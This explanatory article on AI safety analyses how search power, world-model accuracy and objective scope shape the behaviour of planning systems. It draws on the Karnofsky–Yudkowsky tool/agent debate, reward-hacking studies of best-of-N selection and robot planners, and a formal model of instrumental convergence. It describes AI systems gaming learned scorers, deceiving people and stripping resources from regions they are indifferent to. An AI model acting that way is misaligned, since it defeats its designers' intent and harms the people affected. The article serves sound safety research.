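# Search power, world-model accuracy and breadth of objective: which makes an AI system dangerous?

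## What are the three components of a system that chooses by predicted outcomes?

Some AI systems generate several possible outputs, predict what each would lead to, and pick the one whose predicted result scores best. Chess programs choose moves this way, and route planners choose roads. AI safety, the study of how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, is concerned with systems that plan this way in the wider world. Misleading someone is sometimes the most effective way to get a result, and money, computing power and influence help with almost any task. A system that compares enough plans and predicts their results well enough may therefore choose to deceive people or acquire resources, even though nobody asked it to. Deception here means causing false beliefs in people, with or without malice, because those beliefs lead to a better-scoring outcome.

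How many plans the system compares, how well it predicts, and how much of the world its score takes into account are separate, at least in theory, so a designer could try to limit one without changing the others. People have long disagreed about which one to limit and how much less useful that would make the system. Much of the vocabulary of that dispute comes from an argument about Google Maps.

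### A route planner for everything

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He debated his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, first by telephone and then for a month by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Karnofsky argued that if a computer can predict what the world will look like after each possible action, its makers can have it report those predictions and leave the acting to people.

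He first wrote the idea down as a two-line program that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. That program has only a world model. The user thinks up the action and judges the predicted result. Tallinn replied that the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to the predictor. His example was one that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. This leaves the predictor unchanged but adds a loop that runs through candidate actions, a rule for scoring their results, and an internet connection.

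On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller version, which he called the Google Maps AGI (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine able to handle roughly any intellectual task that a person can). With plainer names, and otherwise unchanged in its logic, it runs like this:

```
score = build_score(user_request)
for each candidate in full_list:
    outcome = predict(candidate, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_so_far:
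        best_so_far = score(outcome)
        winner = candidate
report(winner)
```

The opening line turns the user's request into a scoring rule, called the *criterion* or objective. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does. The loop is the *search*, which in his version covers every possible action from a list fixed in advance. Inside the loop, the call to `predict` is the *world model*. It takes a candidate action and a body of data, also fixed and too large for any human to digest, and returns what would happen. The next lines apply the criterion and keep the highest-scoring action so far. The last line shows the user the best action through something like the Google Maps screen, which breaks the action into parts and displays the predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

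Karnofsky held that only the prediction function had to exceed what humans and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn said it was the prediction function. He suspected that the system was safe only as long as it was below human level at something important, such as writing programs or predicting people. Otherwise, he thought, it was an oracle, a machine that can answer any question, and it seemed harmless only because they were imagining it working on a narrow problem. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that precise prediction of individual humans might be impossible at any level of intelligence, just as people cannot predict a given insect's behavior very precisely.

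### The general form

Karnofsky's loop predicts a single outcome for each action and looks at every action there is. Real forecasts are uncertain and real lists are incomplete. Allowing for both gives the general form:

**a\* = the candidate a, among a₁, …, a_N, that maximises Σₒ P(o | a) · S(o)**

The *candidates* a₁ to a_N are possible outputs, such as moves, plans, messages or answers. The *proposal source* is whatever generates them. P(o | a) is the probability that the world model gives to outcome o if the system outputs a, and S(o) is the score that the criterion gives to that outcome. For each candidate, the system multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the products. It then outputs the candidate with the highest total. The scores have to be numbers because, as the Arbital entry *Consequentialist cognition* notes, a mere ranking of outcomes does not determine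 which gamble to take when forecasts are uncertain.

A commuter's choice between two roads illustrates the three components. The motorway takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, while the back road always takes 40. If S is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway's expected score is −42 and the back road's is −40, so the commuter takes the back road.

- Add a candidate, a cut through a housing estate that always takes 35 minutes, and the estate wins.
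- Go back to two roads and correct the model, so that the chance of a jam is 0.1. The motorway rises to −36 and wins.
- Restore the old forecast and change the criterion to one point for arriving within 35 minutes. The motorway scores 0.8, the back road nothing.

N stands for *search power*, the number of candidates the system effectively compares before it chooses. A method that reliably finds the best of a million routes after examining only a thousand has a search power of a million. Search power isn't always visible from outside. In a written debate in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been the Singularity Institute's leading researcher, discussed a poet who plans only a few words ahead and weighs only a couple of options at a time, yet produces a highly polished poem. Ngo doubted whether that was search in the usual sense. Yudkowsky replied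 that explicit planning is just one way to succeed at a search, and that the danger comes from the search being strong, however it works internally.

The quality of P is the *fidelity* of the world model, which includes both *accuracy*, or whether the predictions are right, and *coverage*, or which parts of the world the model represents. A chess program can model the rules perfectly but represent nothing outside the board. Arbital illustrates wider coverage with a chain of events that runs from a chess move to a won game, a won tournament, prize money, a rented car, and milk from the supermarket. A program that models only the board cannot plan to get the milk, however deeply it searches. The part of the world model that matters most for deception is the *model of people*, which predicts what humans will believe, approve or do in response to an output.

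The *objective scope* of S is how much the criterion takes into account: which features of an outcome, over what time, in which places, through which causal routes, and with or without an upper limit. The *horizon* is how far into the future consequences count. "Win this game" has a narrow scope and a short horizon, while Tallinn's oxygen criterion covers a whole planet.

Coverage and scope are easy to confuse because a gap in either can produce the same behaviour. The cut through the housing estate disturbs the people who live there. A planner will choose it if its model contains roads but no residents, or if it predicts the disturbance in detail but gives it no weight. An observer who sees only the chosen route cannot tell which gap caused the choice, but the remedies differ. The first planner needs residents added to P, and the second needs them added to S. Adding them only to S would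 not change the first planner's choice, because a criterion can score only what the model represents.

Few systems contain the formula explicitly. Arbital mentions programs that learn to play the video game Pong by repeating whatever won before. These programs make no explicit forecasts and only behave as if they had looked ahead. The formula describes a system well to the extent that it predicts what the system does when one of the terms changes.

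### Yudkowsky's four parts

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the argument public and complained that the institute had ignored the possibility of a machine that only advises. Yudkowsky replied the same year that four components of the pseudo-code were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: the understanding of what the user wants, the world model, the planner, and the function that explains the result to the user. Understanding what the user wants supplies the criterion and the planner supplies search power, but the explanation function isn't part of any of the three components.

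In the most useful part of his reply, he argues that planning is a problem in its own right. He pointed out that Google Maps does not check all routes, and that a general planner could not possibly check all plans. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can compute exactly where a series of turns will leave the cube, and anyone can count the turns, so both the world model and the criterion are perfect. Even so, by his account, mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some position requires 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. When he wrote, computing the shortest solution for every position was still out of reach. Almost all of the difficulty was in the search, which is good evidence that search power is a separate quantity. It is also evidence against Karnofsky's belief that only the prediction function needed to be better than what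 already existed.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had come to think that his usual terms confused people. In his debate with Ngo, he described the dangerous kind of problem as a search for "states that get fed into a result function and then a result-scoring function". The result function is P and the result-scoring function is S. He also described reality as a complicated function from inputs to probabilities of outputs, and concluded that even a simple goal may require a very complicated input, because the input is a plan that has to fit all the details of the world it passes through.

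Ngo asked Yudkowsky what it would mean to "crank up" such a system. Yudkowsky answered that it would mean running it with "larger bounds on the for loops", over more processors, which raises N. He contrasted MuZero, which could search deeper on demand, with GPT-3, which could not. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and then plans with it, and GPT-3 is OpenAI's text-predicting model from 2020. The contrast holds for a language model that writes one answer and stops, but not when someone draws many answers from the same model and keeps the best, because they can then increase the search by drawing more answers.

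### Two things the division leaves out

In Karnofsky's program, the source of the candidates makes no difference because the list of actions is complete, but in any real system it matters. Yudkowsky noted in 2012 that a general planner will never find the single best answer, and that the answer it finds will depend on both its utility function and what its algorithms make easy to invent. Two systems with the same N, P and S can therefore choose differently because their proposal sources differ. A source that produces only driving directions will never propose bribing a traffic officer, even in a billion candidates, while one trained on everything people have written might propose it in the first hundred.

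The other omission is the *output channel*, meaning whether the system advises or acts. Karnofsky's main point in 2012 was that a "tool" and an "agent" differ in this respect. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human reader, including other actions that would also score well. He saw no reason to expect deception in the summary, because nothing instructs the program to maximise anything when it writes one. This is true of the pseudo-code, where the `report` line is outside the loop, so the score is used to select the route and doesn't affect how the report is worded.

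Yudkowsky doubted that the line could stay there. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by showing a tree of billions of positions. He argued that users would soon demand explanations they could follow, and the program would then have to choose among explanations by predicting their effect on the reader. This would add a second loop of the same form as the first, with a world model that includes a person. In 2021 he went further, arguing that it makes no obvious difference to safety whether a powerful system sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a human reads them and retypes them into an email.

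His laboratory example is persuasive because the human in it understands nothing of what he retypes. A driver using Google Maps is better placed because he knows where he is going and can see when the route is absurd. How much safety an advisory channel adds seems to depend on how well people can check the advice, which varies by task. Proposal source and output channel can each change a system's behaviour while N, P and S stay the same, so the comparisons that follow hold the source and channel fixed unless stated otherwise.

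### Other ways to divide the same systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, identifies the systems worth worrying about by three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

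Strategic awareness requires a world model with enough fidelity, and especially enough coverage. Under Carlsmith's test, a system has it if it could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as an agentic planner but fails this test because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably fail too, since their long-range planning resembles Google Maps and relies on a fairly poor model of the world.

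Agentic planning corresponds to the presence of the whole formula, regardless of how large N is or how wide S is. Carlsmith says systems that can only answer questions can count as agents, but he excludes a language model that writes a business plan on request if it is not selecting its words to promote an objective of its own. Advanced capability is a measure of results. More search and better prediction both raise it, so it doesn't show which of them was responsible. None of the three properties corresponds to objective scope. Carlsmith expressly declines to assume that the objectives are simple or long-term, and he deals with faulty objectives at a later step of his argument.

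Ngo had proposed a finer division in 2020, with six ingredients of agency, each a matter of degree.

- *Self-awareness*, understanding that one is part of the world and affects it, is coverage again: the model has to include the system itself.
- *Planning*, considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones, combines search power with a generous proposal source.
- *Consequentialism*, judging plans by the value of their outcomes, requires that S apply to outcomes and not to the actions themselves.
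- *Scale*, sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future, is objective scope.
- *Coherence*, being unified behind the plan judged best, amounts to having one S for the whole system and not several at odds.
- *Flexibility*, adapting a plan as circumstances change, falls outside the formula, which describes a single choice. A flexible system runs the loop again whenever something new turns up.

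Ngo's list omits accuracy because he treated understanding the world as part of intelligence, and argued that a machine could be very intelligent with little agency. In these terms, P can grow while N and S stay small. Carlsmith's properties identify when a system has become worth worrying about, and Ngo's describe what kind of agent it is. N, P and S are cruder than either set, but an experimenter can try to change one while holding the other two fixed.

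### Four systems compared

A chatbot with *best-of-N* selection draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scorer, usually another trained model, rates highest. It fits the formula less neatly than a chess engine does, because the scorer usually produces a number without separately predicting an outcome and evaluating it. If the scorer has learned from human ratings, that number is in effect a forecast of how much a person would approve of the answer. Yudkowsky told Ngo, in a remark about plans that also applies here, that selecting for humans pressing "approve" is still selecting for an outcome in the world. Although the criterion covers only one reaction to one answer, a high score depends on how a person would judge that answer.

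The general planner in the last row is the hypothetical system that Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky debated. Its objective scope depends on the objective that its users set or its training produced.

| System | Search power | World model | Objective scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Moderate to high, through shortcuts that skip most routes | Fairly accurate on roads and traffic; covers little else | Narrow: time or distance for one trip |
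| Chess engine | Very high | Exact on the rules; covers only the board | Very narrow: the result of one game |
| Chatbot with best-of-N | Low, often a handful to some hundreds of answers | Very broad coverage, people included; uneven accuracy | Narrow in time: the rating of one answer, by way of a person's approval |
| General planner | High | Accurate and broad, people and itself included | Anything from one task to the whole future |

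## What happens when such a system considers more candidates?

When a system compares more candidates, the predicted score of its chosen candidate goes up. The chosen candidate's true value can go up, level off or fall, depending on how the predictions are wrong.

### Measuring search power

The simplest measure of search power adds one bit each time the number of candidates doubles. Picking the best of N candidates therefore counts as log₂ N bits, so the best of 2 is one bit, the best of 1,024 is ten, and the best of a million is about twenty. The count is the same if a shortcut finds the best candidate after examining far fewer than N.

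Considering more candidates also raises the chance of finding a rare one. If a fraction p of the candidates are of some kind, the chance that at least one appears among N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If one candidate in 1,000 is of that kind, the chance is 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. If the criterion ranks that kind above everything else, this is also the chance that the system outputs it. The chance never exceeds Np, so best-of-N selection can make any given output at most N times as likely. If a language model would write an answer once in a billion attempts, the chance that the system outputs it at N = 100 is below one in ten million, however highly the scorer rates it.

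Most research on best-of-N uses a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the outputs that a system produces with selection, asks how many times likelier selection made each one, and averages the logarithms. For best-of-N the answer is

**ln N − (N − 1)/N**

in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. To derive it, let u be the fraction of all possible outputs that score below a given one. That output wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u over the winners is −1/N. The divergence is 1.40 nats at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

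The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), even with a thousand draws.

### Two kinds of prediction error

Suppose that the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each prediction adds an independent error with the same distribution. The system picks the candidate with the highest prediction. Because true value and error contribute equally to the spread of the predictions, the winner's true value is on average half its predicted value. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the winner's average predicted value from 2.18 to 3.55 and its average true value from 1.09 to 1.77. The prediction overestimates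 the winner by more as candidates are added, but the winner still gets better on average.

Now suppose the system predicts every candidate's value exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a true value of 0 and a predicted value of 10. Ordinary candidates almost never reach 10, so the system picks a worthless one whenever one is present.

| Expected value of the chosen candidate | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
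|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions: true value | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Normal errors: predicted value | 2.18 | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Normal errors: true value | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Rare false bonus: predicted value | 1.62 | 3.22 | 7.51 |
| Rare false bonus: true value | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.19 |

With the rare bonus, the true value peaks at around 130 candidates and then falls. At N = 10,000, the candidates almost certainly include a worthless one, and the expected true value is close to zero.

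The second predictor is much better by the usual standards. It is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000, and its mean squared error is 0.1, against 1 for the predictor with normal errors. It also gives better results at N = 10 and N = 100, but at N = 1,000 its results are only about half as good. Whether more search hurts therefore depends on the kind of error, particularly on whether the candidates with the highest predictions still have the highest true values. An average over all candidates can easily fail to show this.

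Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that picking the top scorer among N candidates can overstate the gain by as much as σ√(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates, and that no smaller bound holds. The worst case puts all the error on the winner, as the false bonus does. One error of 10 among 1,000 candidates has a standard deviation of 0.316, so the bound is 0.316 × √999, or 9.99. If predicted scores are normal, the highest of N rises only about as fast as √(2 ln N), which is slower than the bound rises when σ is fixed, so the result a designer can guarantee gets worse without limit as N grows. That guarantee covers the worst pattern of errors, and many real patterns are milder.

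### Reward hacking in language models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it under best-of-N selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which are networks that score answers, usually after training on human preferences. One "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained "proxy" reward models on its judgments and used the proxies to select answers. As N grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. The score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict where the peak would be.

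*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) has since explained part of this. It proves that, for a scorer with a given mean squared error, best-of-N with a well-chosen N can do as well as any method if the underlying model produces good answers often enough, but that performance degrades once N passes a critical value. As in the false-bonus example, the cause is large errors among the top-scoring answers. In the paper's experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the selected answers' scores kept rising.

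*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem under the heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Despite the heading, the theorem allows four outcomes as the number of candidates, N, grows: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls only the third outcome reward hacking. Under the theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once, which would make the best N easy to look for.

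The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if it lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the scorer's ranking, or in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 10.1% at N = 1, 11.2% at N = 2, 1.5% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward turns at most once from the bottom of the scorer's ranking to the top. That is a reasonable assumption for many scorers, but someone who finds that quality has started to fall can't be certain that it will keep falling.

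More data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and N up to 8,192. They varied M, the number of pairwise comparisons behind each proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score at any N grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. Growth in line with log M fits the results almost as well, but the experiments rule out anything much faster. In their theoretical model, the useful amount of divergence also grows as log M, so the useful N grows roughly as a power of M.

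These experiments cannot distinguish a fault in the world model from a fault in the criterion. A reward model produces a single number, so when it overrates an answer, it may have wrongly predicted the answer's effect on the reader or wrongly valued that effect. Experiments with robots can separate the two, because a physics simulator can supply the predictions and a written rule can supply the score.

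### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of candidates, N, and the accuracy of the simulator while keeping the criterion and the proposal source fixed. The proposals came from π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 test cases. Each test case combined a task, such as putting an apple on a plate, with safety rules about how to grasp things and about staying clear of obstacles and simulated human hands.

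At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted what each would do over five control steps. The scoring criterion weighted safety and progress on the task equally, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence before planning again. The simulator was perfect in one condition. In the others, the researchers added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors affected only the predictions, and the robot always acted in the correct physics.

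| Predictions | N | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Three faulty simulators together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With perfect predictions, considering more candidates cut the rate of violations by more than half. With faulty predictions, the robot kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. Even with a bad simulator, extra search was still slightly better than none on average.

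Results on some tasks did get worse with more candidates. In the hardest "human safety" tasks, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task where the simulated arm responded too weakly, the robot completed the task every time, but violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. The clearest case of reward hacking was a frying-pan task with errors in object positions. As N rose from 5 to 75, these errors raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct simulator's reward for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished this task with the faulty predictions, but always did with perfect predictions at high N.

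The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and the single tasks had only ten episodes at each N. Among 60 cases and three kinds of error, some would have looked bad by chance. The decline in the human-safety tasks looks more reliable because it persisted when the researchers extended the comparison to 18 repetitions per case. Safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, but stayed above 80% with the perfect simulator.

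The study's most useful distinction is between accepted and missed unsafe choices. In an *accepted* unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but the plan makes so much progress on the task that the system chooses it anyway. This is a fault of the criterion and can happen even with perfect predictions. In a *missed* unsafe choice, the simulator fails to predict a violation that occurs, which is a fault of the world model. Missed choices can't explain the violations that occurred in 4.5% of episodes under the perfect simulator. Those might come from accepted choices, from moments when no safe candidate was available, or from trouble that began too early for the five-step window to show the violation.

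Missed choices became more common as N grew. Between N = 5 and N = 75, they rose from 17 to 50 with the arm that was too weak and from 16 to 42 with the arm that was too strong, across 400 episodes each. For errors in object positions, the researchers applied a stricter rule to saved decisions, which discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and then picked the remaining one with the most progress. Missed choices still rose from 95 to 161. Part of that rise may be due to the counting, since the researchers left out decisions with no apparently safe candidate, and there were 268 of these at N = 5.

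A filter that relies on the same simulator can't catch a missed choice, because the simulator has already marked it as safe. Giving safety more weight would reduce accepted choices but not missed ones. Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, which helped modestly in some conditions.

### Looking further ahead with a poor model

A planner can also increase its search by considering longer plans. With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 three-step plans and about a million ten-step ones. Longer plans also depend more on the world model's accuracy, because each predicted step starts from the one before. If each step is independently wrong with probability ε, a prediction of t steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^t. At an error rate of 5%, 86% of three-step predictions are entirely correct, compared with 36% of twenty-step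 ones.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares planners in a toy simulation of a software team, which scores points for finished work and loses them for bugs and accumulated shortcuts. A planner that looked three steps ahead with an exact model scored 7.5. A simple rule with no model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. A planner that looked two steps ahead, using a language model to predict each next state, scored 0.0, which was worse than both methods that used no model.

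The comparison has flaws. The researchers gave the language model one less step of lookahead because it was slow, and they treated any reply that their program could not read as a prediction that nothing would change. If that happened often, the planner was choosing among plans it could not tell apart, which is a different failure from picking plans that the model overrated. The researchers also wrote the framework that produced the winning model.

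A second test in the same work suggests that a model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works for planning. One learned model predicted 75% of ordinary test transitions exactly and earned a return of 5.6 when used for planning, while another predicted 70% exactly and earned −2.6. Both got every transition wrong when tested on values ten times larger than those in training. A planner may steer toward such unfamiliar states if the model mistakenly predicts high scores there.

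Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a published world model and found a sharper mismatch between accuracy and success at planning. Singh tested three trained versions on steering a dot through two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116 times the error from assuming that nothing moves. When the goal was 25 frames away, accuracy helped, and the versions reached it in 78%, 84% and 94% of attempts respectively. At 100 frames the figures were 54%, 12% and 20%, so the least accurate version did best. The two more accurate versions overshot and on average ended up farther from the goal than random movement did. Tripling the number of steps allowed raised the least accurate version's success rate to 80% and hardly helped the others.

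Three versions, each trained once, are too few to establish a general rule. The least accurate one also used a single past frame while the others used three, which might explain the result. Still, the result shows that a lower one-step error doesn't guarantee better long-range plans.

The usual response to an unreliable model is to plan fewer steps ahead. In four simulated control tasks, *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how many steps ahead a trained planner looked. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the planner scored between 9% and 86% lower on three of the four tasks than it did at the original setting of six.

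Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis gave a theoretical reason for this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They treated planning with a model estimated from limited data as a form of overfitting. A longer horizon increases the number of policies, or rules for acting, that could come out best under some possible model. The planner is then choosing from a larger set, so it is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data. A shorter horizon ignores some real consequences but makes this mistake less likely, and the less data there is, the stronger the case for a shorter horizon. The horizon is part of the objective's scope, so here an inaccurate world model is a reason to narrow the objective.

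### An accurate model with a bad criterion

Bakshi and Bose ran the reverse of the robot-arm experiment, giving a planner the exact simulator and a criterion learned from preferences between pairs of short clips. The planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations. At each step it generated 256 candidate variations on its plan and carried out an average of them, weighted towards those that scored highest. Searching "harder" meant concentrating the weight on the very best candidates, which raises the divergence without adding candidates.

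In one task, an arm had to open a drawer. The imitating policy opened it in all 10 runs. The researchers then labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true scores, and their preferences agreed with the true ranking on about 98% of the pairs where they could see a difference. With a criterion trained on those labels, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and hard search in none. Under hard search, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and true return was 76% lower than for the imitating policy, even though every physical prediction was exact.

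Further tests pointed to the 55 pairs that the labeller had marked as too close to call. Near-ties have little effect on agreement with human judgment, but a planner choosing among 256 small variations has to rank them constantly. Another criterion, trained on 500 synthetic labels, got 88% of unseen pairs right, yet its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true returns on the planner's own candidates.

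The researchers also replaced the exact simulator with a learned one, which lets us compare the two kinds of fault. The other task in this check was to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run.

| True return under hard search | Cheetah | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No search (imitating policy) | 412 | 898 |
| Exact model, true criterion | 980 | 1,090 |
| Learned model, true criterion | 688 | 1,013 |
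| Exact model, learned criterion | 262 | 504 |
| Learned model, learned criterion | 255 | 650 |

Search beat the imitating policy when it used the true criterion, even with an imperfect model, but did worse than that policy when it used the learned criterion, even with an exact model. Faulty criteria don't necessarily always matter more than faulty models, since the learned simulator here was fairly good and a worse one would have hurt performance more. Search with a learned criterion also helped in a window-opening task, with every amount of labelled data tested. In a separate best-of-N test on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, a scorer trained on 500 pairs did worse than a single noisy action once N reached 16, while one trained on 2,000 pairs did better at every N. All the tasks were simulated, and most of the figures are averages of ten runs.

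On the drawer task, replacing the learned model with the exact one lowered the true return from 650 to 504 when the criterion was faulty. With so few runs the drop may be chance, but a real drop would make sense. A more accurate model stops the planner from choosing plans because of mistaken predictions. This removes the unsafe choices in the robot-arm study whose danger the model missed, but not those whose danger the criterion accepted. Even a planner that predicts every consequence correctly picks the plan its criterion ranks highest, and considering more candidates helps it find that plan.

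## Does a narrow objective remove the reason to acquire resources?

Giving an AI system a modest goal may not be enough to prevent harmful plans, because the system could still have reasons to acquire resources. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. If this is right, even a system that only has to sell today's bread could have a use for extra money, computing power or influence. Whether it does would depend largely on how its goal is limited.

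### Five ways to narrow a criterion

An AI system that runs a bakery might score each predicted outcome by how much bread the bakery sells. Its designers could narrow that criterion in five ways.

- *Few features*: the score counts loaves sold and ignores waste, staff hours and noise.
- *Short horizon*: only loaves sold before closing time today count.
- *Small region*: only sales at the shop in Mill Street count.
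- *Upper limit*: the score rises until the shop has sold 200 loaves and then stays flat.
- *Restricted causal routes*: a sale counts only if it came about through baking, pricing or display. Customers who turn up because the rival bakery burned down add nothing.

A criterion can be narrow in one of these ways and wide in the others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", with closed-ended ones, such as "have fun tonight". This distinction concerns limits in time and space, so a closed-ended goal like "have fun tonight" can still set no limit on how much fun to have or on what anyone may do to have it.

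Only the restriction on causal routes limits how the system gets results. The other four determine which results earn points and leave the system free to get them in any way it can. It can also use up anything the criterion ignores without lowering its score. A bakery system scored only on today's sales in Mill Street might borrow heavily, buy up flour meant for a hospital, or spread a rumour about the rival's kitchen.

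### An agent that strips a region it does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the job. Some critics replied that a machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test that reply.

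The model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions need resources, some produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. Each region's final state has a score, and the agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total score. The agent therefore has unlimited search power and an exact world model, so only its objective can vary.

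The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that uses up no resources on balance and yields some new ones. Solar panels are the real-world example, since they repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If the agent can take a cheap lunch in an indifferent region without disturbing an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources there. Taking them costs nothing, even if they turn out to be useless.
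- If those resources pay for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- A little concern for the region does not change this, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's own state can make to the score.

They illustrate the results with a universe made of bits. Each region is a row of cells showing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to flip a cell. It gets points for 1s in the regions it cares about.

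Suppose an agent starts with no energy in a world of two regions with four cells each. Its score counts only the first region, where every cell shows 0. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own cells to flip the other two, which scores 2. If it burns all four of the neighbour's cells, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. A penalty of 0.4 points for each neighbouring cell burned would be too small to stop it, because burning all four would still score 2.4. At 0.6 points per cell, it would leave them alone.

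Adding the neighbouring region to the criterion is not enough to protect it either. An agent rewarded for 1s everywhere will flip some of the neighbour's cells and burn others. It would leave the region as the inhabitants want it only if its criterion rewarded the states they want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is easy, so the case rests on the assumptions. The model assumes that nobody resists the agent, that it faces no deadlines, and that it finds every useful plan. They concede that a real system may fail to find such plans. To defend applying the model to the Earth, they point out that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules in living matter. The asteroid belt has more energy, but that doesn't protect the Earth, because the agent can take both. This defence fits a machine much stronger than all of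 humanity, but they accept that for a weaker one, trade may be the easiest way to get what people have.

### Does the danger lie in the plans?

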